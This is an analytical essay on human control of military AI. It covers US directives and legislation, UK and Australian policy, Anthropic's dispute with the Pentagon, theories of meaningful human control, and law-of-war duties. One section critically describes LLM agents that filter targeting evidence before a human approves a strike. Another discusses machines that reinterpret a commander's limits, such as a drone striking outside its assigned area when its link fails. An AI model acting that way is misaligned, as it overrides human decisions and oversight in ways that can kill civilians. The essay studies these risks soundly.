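The directive's requirements for a program can depend on where it runs. If engineers build the launcher-ranking program into a weapon's fire-control computer, it becomes a function of a semi-autonomous weapon. It is then exempt from senior review, but the directive's requirements for testing, training and a clear interface apply. If they run the same program on a server at headquarters and send the coordinates to a gun crew, neither the review nor those requirements apply, so the directive does not require anyone to show how often the program mistakes irrigation pipe for rockets.

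Those who think this is a mistake can point to the judgements software made before the officer in version A saw the truck. It had found the truck, labelled it and ranked it above fifty-six other candidates. An error at that stage can kill the same people as an error in an autonomous drone. Software at headquarters can also repeat its error across every unit that uses it, whereas a faulty seeker affects only the weapons that carry it.

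Newer software makes the boundary harder to defend. Just Security cites what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions while presenting commanders with options. It is unclear where such agents would fit in the directive. If autonomy is spread across a network of sensors, planning software and weapons, examining only the weapon could miss the part of the system where the choice was effectively made.

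The contrary view is that other rules already cover decision-support software, because a person remains responsible for the strike. Targeting doctrine requires positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and approval by someone with the authority to give it. The rules of engagement and the law of war apply whether software or a scout identified the target. Armies have never put every map, informant and intelligence report through a weapons review, and on this view it would be slow and odd to start. The Pentagon's AI principles also apply to AI that isn't part of a weapon.

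This argument is right that rules apply to separate software, but most of them govern what the officer does with a recommendation, not whether the recommendation deserves trust. An officer who gets a bad tip from a scout can ask what the scout saw, but may have no practical way to find out how the software behind a ranked list works or how often it fails. Someone has to establish that before the officer sees the list.

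Congress has begun to require this kind of assessment, though slowly. The 2026 act orders a department-wide framework for testing the AI models the Pentagon uses, covering performance, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. Basumallik and colleagues report that the framework is due in June 2027 and that the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven, which every combatant command uses, should easily qualify. A specialised program that nominates targets for a few dozen officers might not, although its mistakes could matter much more than those of a widely used document summariser.

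### Britain and Australia

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across the ministry's work, including software unconnected to weapons. It requires projects to assess their ethical risks and each defence organisation to have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. A program that ranks targets therefore falls within the rules whether it runs at headquarters or inside a missile.

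Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The phrase is about as flexible as the American one and no clearer about how much a person must understand or decide. The British policy has the advantage of covering more of the process that leads to a strike.

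Australia set out its approach to autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks in 2019, before adopting a Defence AI Policy in March 2026. It called the approach a "system of control" that covers design, testing, training, rules of engagement, use and evaluation after an operation. On this view, control over an attack is the sum of many decisions by different people at different times. This is a realistic account of how armed forces work, but it carries a risk that each person in a long chain may reasonably assume someone else checked the target.

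### The attempt to rewrite the rules

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with a policy of faster adoption, reliable systems and accountable commanders. The memorandum does not mention the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it does not require the Pentagon to keep or remove it.

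The memorandum defines an AI system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action as needed, which may indicate where policy is heading. A supervised weapon could meet that test without anyone approving its targets in advance. However, the definition applies to AI in general, and the Pentagon could reasonably set a stricter standard for lethal force.

The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the Pentagon may be late or may not have published the result. The 2023 text requires developmental and operational tests of AI in weapons. NOTUS's claim that the directive does not cover testing protocols for AI is therefore too strong, though it is fair for AI outside weapons.

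The memorandum also ordered a separate policy, on the same 90-day timetable, on AI in national security systems generally. That policy might be a better place than Directive 3000.09 for rules on software that nominates targets, because its coverage need not depend on whether the software counts as a weapon.

Congress was meanwhile writing its own rules into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. It would put into law both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly had championed that idea, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human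 responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), and the committee combined much of his proposal with a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

The Senate text would make the vague standard somewhat more specific. Covered systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an operation, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The records could make a large practical difference, because investigators could use them to reconstruct why a machine chose a particular truck. The supervision requirement would be harder to apply to a drone meant to keep hunting after jamming cuts its link. A preset time limit might count as a way to end the operation, but it would not allow human supervision.

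The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and a Pentagon study of whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Its text would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Even with these provisions, the bill was not hostile to autonomy, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon might not be able to do all the testing. Liang notes that the office responsible for operational tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

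The House version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon, but it dealt more directly with decision support. A summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes an order to update the rules for autonomous weapons and for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The new rules would cover approval, testing, human involvement, auditing and rapid retesting. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed the proposal to lawmakers' concern about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. This wording would bring the software in version A within the policy. Its effect would depend on what the Pentagon then required, since an analyst's glance could count as "human involvement".

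Small differences in definition could also have large effects. S. 4656, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, defines an autonomous weapon much as the directive does, as one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. Another Senate bill, S. 4697, uses the words "identify, select, or engage". Because of the "or", a literal reading would include a homing missile that engages a target a person has chosen, though the directive treats such a missile as semi-autonomous. It would still exclude separate targeting software, because the definition begins with "a weapon system".

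On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the one that the House had passed in July. The announcement did not list the AI provisions, so it does not show whether the Senate's language on human judgement survived. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) called the House committee's text of the same day the final version, while *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that the two chambers had each released versions. The bill was not law as of that date, so the requirement for appropriate human judgement still rested on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite itself and that the president had told it to rewrite.

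### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict how armed forces use its product. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth argued in his strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards.

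Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. A supplier is well placed to make this argument about predictability because it has tested its model in ways that a customer may not have. Amodei did not argue that such weapons were always wrong, and his objection might no longer hold if models improve.

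The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, not the company that sells a tool, should decide how the armed forces use it. The democratic case for this is strong. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander who depends on a model needs to know that its maker won't withdraw it during a battle. The case is weaker if the requirement that use be "lawful" is meant to be the only safeguard. American law did not define how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs, and the directive that sets the standard could be waived and, by June, was awaiting revision.

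Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". The best known was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other defence contractors as well as its own contract.

In June the White House turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy, without naming Anthropic. Its memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational need or testing. An agency could plausibly treat a contract clause that forbids a category of use as a way to prevent use,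 even though such a clause differs from a switch that turns a model off. Any supplier that wants to keep limits like Anthropic's therefore has to contend with a presidential policy as well as a reluctant customer.

Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would have had little effect on decision-support collaboration even if the company had kept it. A model could still have ranked sixty possible launchers, recommended a weapon for each and drafted the orders, as long as a person approved the strikes.

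## What makes human control meaningful

A person can approve every strike without controlling any of them. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing for diplomats, gives the example of somebody who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon fires only when this person presses the button, but they decide nothing about whom it kills. Theories of meaningful human control are meant to identify what is missing, and they differ on how much a person has to know and do, whether one person has to do it all, and whether control has to be exercised at the time of the attack.

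### From a phrase to a set of requirements

The phrase had entered the debate seven months earlier with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). The British campaign group was responding to its government's promise to Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting a drone fire based on data from its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that people always set some limits on a weapon's mission, so the promise ruled out very little unless the government said what control involved.

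The group proposed three requirements for each individual attack. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting any object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may hit several objects, but a machine should not move on to another attack without fresh human consideration.

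*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) gave a longer list of requirements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and people who can act and intervene in time. It also argued that control begins with design and training and continues through investigations after the fighting. A companion paper from Article 36 (2016), the group Moyes ran, has the same list. It answers critics who found "meaningful" vague by saying that "appropriate" or "effective" would also leave open what control consists of. This is true, and it counts equally against the US standard of appropriate human judgement, but it doesn't make "meaningful" any clearer.

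Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They looked at what its advocates had written and at how armed forces already used weapons, and identified three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful
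- the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control.

Horowitz and Scharre give an example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to act and relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, and computers guide the missile. They hold that this pilot still has meaningful control. In Just Security, they argued that if a definition rules out many weapons that forces have used for decades without controversy, it must be one that does not capture what is new about autonomy.

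That is a useful check on theorists, but it assumes that existing practice involved enough control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that practice has lowered the standard. Since the 1960s, air defence systems have turned operators from active controllers into supervisors who may have only a few seconds to react. Bode also examined loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. The anti-personnel models in the sample could fly for 15 minutes to six hours, and their precise target may be unknown at launch. Governments did not openly decide that this much control was enough. If existing practice sets the standard, each reduction in control makes the next one look normal.

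Horowitz and Scharre note that people want human control for different reasons. Some value it because it helps forces obey the existing law of war. For them, a machine that obeyed the law more reliably than soldiers do would weaken the case for human control. Others hold that a weapon outside human control would be unacceptable even if all its attacks were lawful, because a person should bear moral responsibility for a killing.

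### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control in 2018. They started from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems, including the software, its operators and the organisation around them, and proposed two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

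Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. One test is to change a fact and ask whether the outcome would change. The officer in the truck example wants to hit rocket launchers and spare farmers, so the system should hold fire if the truck is carrying irrigation pipe. In version A, the officer approves a strike on a truck that software has flagged. Pipe and rockets may look the same in the analyst's image, so the strike goes ahead. In version B, the officer sends a drone to hunt for launchers, and the result depends on its sensors. If they can distinguish pipe from rockets when the analyst can't, the drone responds to the officer's reasons better than the officer does in version A.

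A machine can be predictable and still fail this test. A landmine reliably explodes when somebody steps on it, but it responds the same way to a soldier and a child.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Signing an approval is not enough, because an officer who does not know how often the software mistakes pipes for rockets has a poor grasp of what the signature authorises.

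The theory explains the button-presser well, since the presses respond to a light and not to any reason for killing someone. It is less helpful when a commander wants speed but the designer built in caution, because it does not settle whose reasons the weapon should follow. It may also permit too much for some critics of autonomous weapons. A sufficiently good machine could satisfy tracking, and an engineer or commander who understood it could satisfy tracing, without anyone deciding on the particular attack, so anyone who thinks a human must make each decision to kill needs a further argument.

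### Where the five conditions come from

The five conditions of control combine these accounts. Information is the most widely supported requirement. Article 36 asks for more information than Horowitz and Scharre do, because it wants the operator to know why a person or system suggested the target.

The time condition comes from the 2016 papers, which use "timely" in several senses. Article 36 worries that information goes stale between the decision and the attack. Roff and Moyes say that a timely intervention could take anything from picoseconds to days, and that another machine could make it. But a person cannot weigh evidence in a picosecond. The condition is closer to a requirement that Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, found in earlier definitions: operators need enough time to comprehend the incoming information and decide.

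The requirement that a human be able to refuse or stop an attack comes mainly from Article 36. In its November 2013 briefing, the group expects a commander to be able to suspend or cancel an attack if necessary. Horowitz and Scharre do not list the ability to stop a weapon after launch as a requirement, and many homing missiles would not meet it.

Both Article 36 and Roff and Moyes require predictability, and Horowitz and Scharre's requirement for design and testing supports it. Article 36 explains that predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that searches a larger area or searches for longer is under less control, because people may come and go and the commander's aims may change. However, a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

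Article 36 listed accountability as a condition from the start, whereas Horowitz and Scharre treat it as a purpose of control. Tracing makes the condition more demanding because the person accountable for the attack must also have understood the system. None of these accounts includes a minimum for each condition or a rule for whether more of one can make up for too little of another.

### The truck again

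Version B gave the drone twelve square kilometres and forty minutes. Suppose the officer instead watches live video of a single four-hectare field, one three-hundredth of that area, and sees the truck and no people. The officer then gives the drone two minutes to attack any launcher in that field.

| Condition | Approving the strike (version A) | Hunting across the farmland (version B) | Hunting in one field |
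|---|---|---|---|
| Information | An image, a ranking and a harm estimate, but no error rate | The ground and the civilians on it, but not this truck | The field, the truck and what is near it |
| Time | Perhaps four minutes for each candidate | Perhaps an hour before launch, then seconds | Enough to study the field before launch |
| Power to refuse or stop | Until the gun fires | Before launch, then only while the link works | Before launch, then only while the link works |
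| Predictability | High for the gun, unknown for the software | Low, unless tests covered similar farmland | Higher, since little can change in two minutes |
| Accountability | The officer signs, perhaps without understanding the software | The officer answers for the limits, if they understood the drone | The officer answers for the limits and for this field |

Version A gives the officer four minutes per candidate, assuming the officer reviews all sixty in a four-hour shift. The officer has full authority to refuse, but little basis for doing so. If the truck turns out to be carrying pipe, investigators will find the officer's name on the approval. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person takes the blame for a process they barely influenced. Version A can therefore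 fail on information, time and predictability, and satisfy accountability only formally.

Armed forces already give orders much like the single-field order. Sensor-fused shells, such as the German SMArt 155, search an area that the commander sets shortly before firing and strike the first object that matches a stored pattern, such as an engine's heat. Article 36 noted that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match. But it reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander should know what else is at risk and be able to apply the law. On that reasoning, the single-field order meets the information, time and predictability conditions better than version A, though the drone makes the final match by itself.

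Even with meaningful control, an officer could order a drone to destroy a truck that turns out to be full of pipe, since neither the officer nor the drone may be able to see under the tarpaulin. Meaningful control makes the officer responsible for that mistake.

### Control across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who has studied military targeting, thinks these tests are too narrow. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof argued that armed forces exercise control through the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on planned coordinates may know little about the target and relies on the people who chose and checked it. Asking only whether the pilot has meaningful control would therefore miss most of the control that exists. Other researchers have extended the idea to a weapon's entire life, from research to retirement.

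Ekelhof's account describes real operations better than the image of one person with a button, but a well-run process can still contain an attack that nobody considered. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argues that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". One reason, given by Article 36, is that a large operation can look lawful as a whole and still contain unlawful attacks. Ekelhof's account works best where somebody in the process has the duty and the means to check the particular target, as an analyst does before a planned strike.

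### Agency shared with machines

Widening the process also brings in more machines. Bode defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act, and argues that when people work with AI, their agency becomes distributed between them and the machines through their interaction. Each arrangement may leave more room for the person or for the machine. Bode criticises the UK ministry's 2018 approach of giving people and machines the tasks each does best, because it assumes that their strengths are fixed. Adding a machine changes how people work and can create new weaknesses.

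In version A, the label "probable launcher" may affect what the analyst sees under the tarpaulin, so it would be hard to tell whether the analyst or the software identified the target. Bode therefore wants armed forces to map how much humans and machines each contribute to each task. A large role for machines may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets.

But describing software as having agency could give people an excuse. Article 36 objects to treating weapons as agents. In its view, machines carry out a process that a commander has to anticipate when judging an attack; they do not apply the law. No court can punish the ranking software, so if it shares the agency, its share of the blame may fall on nobody. Bode recognises this problem and still wants people to keep a strong role. Distributed agency is therefore more useful for explaining how a decision was made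 than for deciding who is responsible for it.

### Agents that act before anyone approves

Newer software agents built on large language models could shift the balance further. They can choose their own tools and sensors and try again if the results fall short. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) focuses mainly on agents that combine battlefield data. A commander who thinks there is a hostage on one of several trucks might ask the agent which one. The agent could compare feeds, notice a colour that matches the hostage's clothes in three of them, and give a probable answer.

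Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents attractive: initiative, interpretation, the ability to break goals into smaller ones, and a memory that changes as they work. Together, they mean the agent decides which evidence matters, when there is enough of it, and whether to consult a person. Programmers can write rules for when it must ask, but a language model may still interpret those rules.

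The argument is that human judgement is meaningful only if it helps explain why an attack happened. How data are selected and interpreted largely explains why a force hit one target and not another. If an agent selects and interprets the data, human judgement is missing from an important part of the explanation, even if a person approves the strike at the end. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, but the officer's omission explains why an innocent person faces trial.

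Davidovic doubts that other human involvement would make up for this. Developers and testers are too far from the outcome, because the agent changes its plans as circumstances change. Live supervision would need another AI system, because no person could follow so much processing.

The police comparison also reveals a weakness in the argument. The officer who left out the video is human, and the prosecutor still lost control of the decision. Commanders have always depended on staff who filter what they see, so if filtered evidence alone defeated a commander's judgement, the problem would long predate AI. But a commander can question staff officers, as with a scout, and can also discipline them for omissions. An agent that kept a readable record of the evidence it discarded would partly address this concern, though somebody would need time to read it.

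It is also unclear how widely armed forces use such agents. Davidovic discusses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, but says there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does call for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) caution that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. Davidovic's argument concerns only some agents and does not show that the image-recognition software in version A removes human judgement. But if the army replaced that software with an agent that chose which fields to film and which sightings to drop, the officer might see no difference on the screen.

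Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and urges governments to rely less on human judgement as a safeguard and to put more effort into testing and into limits that no language model interprets. This conclusion is uncomfortable for supporters of meaningful human control, because it implies that insisting on nominal approval could distract from measures that would protect people better.

### Command instead of control

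Hepworth and colleagues also want to move away from control, but for military reasons. They argue that it makes little sense to build autonomous machines and then require constant oversight, especially when an enemy can jam the radio link. Their alternative, "meaningful human command", comes from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. A machine would act within its commander's intent, and accountability would rest on the controls and norms of the whole military unit.

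The paper's example is a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander asks an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, chooses one of three routes, and orders the vehicle to send a message with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once contact returns, and the soldier reaches hospital. The paper presents this as disciplined initiative, the kind of independence commanders want from good subordinates.

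The example is much less reassuring when the machine is using lethal force. Suppose the drone in version B finds a possible launcher just outside its twelve square kilometres as the link fails. By the same reasoning, it might infer that the officer's real aim was to destroy launchers, and attack. If the target is actually a farm truck, approval or disapproval afterwards cannot undo the harm to the driver. The officer chose the boundary partly because of what they knew about the civilians inside it, so a machine that reinterprets the boundary overrides the officer's best-informed decision.

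Devitt (2023), whom Hepworth and colleagues credit with the term "meaningful human command", proposed a stricter version with well-bounded instructions for a range of situations, modelled on the advance directives that patients write about their medical care. An order could forbid the drone from ever attacking outside the box. This would preserve much of the officer's control but remove some of the flexibility that makes mission command attractive. The comparison with subordinates also has limits. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines.

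### Designing for control

A research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization has treated meaningful human control as a design problem. In its approach, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, either to produce a wanted effect or to prevent an unwanted one. Designers should therefore plan for control from the start and test for it, as they would for range or accuracy. Several people can make the relevant choices, before an operation as well as during it.

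This approach turns some of the five conditions into things engineers can build and measure. For version A, a design team could show the software's error rate beside each recommendation, or ask the analyst to judge the image before revealing the label. It could then put pictures of pipe among the launchers and count how many of them the analyst caught. For version B, the team could test whether the officer correctly predicted what the drone would attack, and whether the drone stopped when the link failed.

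A system can be designed so that people can control an attack, but commanders decide whether they get the chance to. A system may pass its tests when an officer has ten minutes for each target, but if headquarters wants ten times as many strikes, the officer may have only one. Designers also have to decide how many identification errors are acceptable, because the definition of control doesn't include a number.

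## The law of war and the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The law of war gives duties to people. It does not mention meaningful human control or set an acceptable rate of identification errors. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must not attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if either judgment turns out to be wrong. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but lawyers generally regard these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It is hard to work out how a person can perform these duties through a machine.

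### Verifying the target

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer whose depot is under rocket fire may therefore act on less evidence than one who has hours to decide. But the officer must still make every check that is reasonably possible, such as pointing a second camera at a suspicious truck if one is available.

Software can do some of the checking, as radar has for decades. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's process is good enough for the attack to be lawful. The officer in version A of the truck example has little basis for judging the process, because the screen shows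 no error rate.

Even if the software has a low error rate, most of the trucks it flags can be harmless when real targets are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone video shows 1,000 covered trucks, ten of which carry rockets. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 59 trucks, of which about 50 are harmless. A flag is a good reason to look at a truck more closely, but in this example an officer who attacked because of the flag alone would be wrong more than four times in five.

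The law requires a closer check of a target if one is feasible, and whether it is feasible may depend on how many strikes headquarters wants that day. A commander would struggle to argue that a proper check was impossible if the only obstacle was the commander's own quota, but the law has no precise rule on how much an army may rush its own decisions.

In version B, the officer cannot verify the truck before sending the drone, because they do not know it is there. On the ICRC's reading, the officer must make sure before launch that any strike the drone might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the drone is active. That includes allowing for changes the officer could reasonably foresee. An officer could probably meet this standard only with a small area and a short time limit.

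It also depends on the kind of target. Missiles, tanks and warships are military by nature, but an ordinary object can become a target because of its use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. A weapon that recognises buses cannot detect that change. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so the order in version B avoids this problem, but the drone's stored pattern may still match a truckload of pipe.

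Lawyers also disagree about what counts as "an attack" when one weapon can make several strikes. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. If the drone's whole forty minutes were a single attack, a legal review of that attack could overlook one unlawful strike. If the attack began only when the drone found the truck, the legal duties would apply when no person was making a decision. The ICRC's reading avoids both problems, but other lawyers do not have to accept it.

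### Weighing harm and calling off the attack

Proportionality is harder to automate. Software can estimate how many people are within range of a warhead, but it cannot calculate how many deaths would be excessive for destroying one launcher, because the law provides no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. In version A, a person makes that comparison, but it still depends on the target being identified correctly, since destroying irrigation pipe brings no military advantage.

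The officer in version B has to make the comparison in advance and could turn it into a rule, such as not attacking if the drone detects anybody within 100 metres. The judgement behind the rule is human, and the drone might apply it more consistently than a tired crew would. But the rule will fail if circumstances change in a way it does not cover. If the army moves its ammunition out of the depot after twenty minutes, destroying a launcher becomes less valuable, but the rule will still allow the same risk to civilians.

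The duty to cancel applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In version A, the gun crew can hold fire, but they have only coordinates and an order, so they are unlikely to learn much about the target. In version B, the officer can learn nothing more about the truck once jamming has cut the link. This does not automatically make the weapon unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas the drone may search for forty minutes, which is long enough for a family to come back from market. The longer a weapon operates beyond recall, the more its lawfulness depends on what the officer knew at launch.

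### Who answers for a mistake

The law of war places its obligations on states and people, not on machines. A state is responsible for violations by its forces whatever equipment they used, even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and it may owe compensation. Convicting a person of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, though international courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough. An officer who attacks a truck in the honest and reasonable belief that it is carrying rockets has probably committed no crime, even if the driver was a farmer.

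This would also be true if a human scout had made the mistake, so AI did not create the problem. But software can divide the relevant knowledge among more people. The engineers may know the error rate, and headquarters may know that analysts have four minutes for each target, while the officer who signs the approval knows neither. Each of them could be careless without knowing enough to be guilty of a crime. Prosecutors would have a better case against a commander who had read several reports of burning pipe trucks and kept using the software.

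The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over weapons. This seems right about blame, because it is unfair to punish someone for an outcome they could not influence. It is less convincing about states, which can owe compensation for an attack that no individual properly controlled.

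### The case for leaving the law alone

Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is enough, bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. That law applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. It already prohibits weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, as well as attacks that breach the duties described above. A treaty that repeated these rules would add little, and one that went further might ban weapons that could comply with them.

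At a meeting in Geneva that September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does, according to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. India wanted the talks to continue but warned against stigmatising new technology.

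A drone that could reliably tell pipe from rockets would spare farmers whom an analyst's mistake might kill. This possible humanitarian benefit deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends on how the drone performs where it is used, and a state that chooses its own methods of control may also be the only one to see the test results.

### The Red Cross case for new rules

The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and thinks it already prohibits some autonomous weapons. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC is particularly concerned about this risk in weapons that keep learning after activation and in swarms that behave unexpectedly as a group.

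The ICRC wants a treaty because the general duties in existing law leave too much for each army to interpret, such as whether forty minutes is too long or twelve square kilometres too large. It proposes a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and another on those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and would allow them only where there are no civilians. People would have to be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off. The order in version B would not meet the condition on civilians, because some farmers are still on the land.

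According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most such weapons in ways close to these limits. Most are defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles or other military equipment. Many are fixed in place, and people supervise almost all of them. The ICRC worries that forces are moving away from this practice as they buy weapons that search for targets and use them in more varied places. The main precedent it cites is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had used the lasers widely.

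The case for new rules is strongest for weapons that target people. A tank's identity does not change during an attack, but a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds, and the law then forbids attacking them. The signs can be as slight as a dropped rifle or a raised hand. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could select people without a significant risk of violating the law. It also expects such weapons to reach police forces and armed groups. Existing law looks much more adequate for a gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea.

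### How the Geneva talks describe human control

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done most of the drafting.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles also allow interaction between people and machines to take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life, so they do not require a person to approve each target.

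The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it in response to delegates' comments. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the November 2024 version, which prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Thirteen months later, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had replaced that prohibition with weaker wording, under which such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that use is lawful, and states "should" ensure it through various measures. An army could break the earlier rule just by using a weapon without this control, whereas under the later wording it would be harder to show that the army had done anything prohibited.

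The December 2025 measures are still fairly concrete. A person has to assess the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. It should also have a timely means of deactivation "and/or" a way to destroy or deactivate itself. Because of the "or", a drone that switches itself off after forty minutes might satisfy that last measure even if nobody could stop it sooner.

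"Context-appropriate" left open whether control has to be direct. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation where the chair asked delegations whether people could instead exercise control before a weapon selects its target. The GGE's final report of September 2026 seems to allow this, since Italy described it as recognising judgement and control exercised "directly or indirectly". If so, the hour that the officer in version B spends studying the farmland counts as a form of control.

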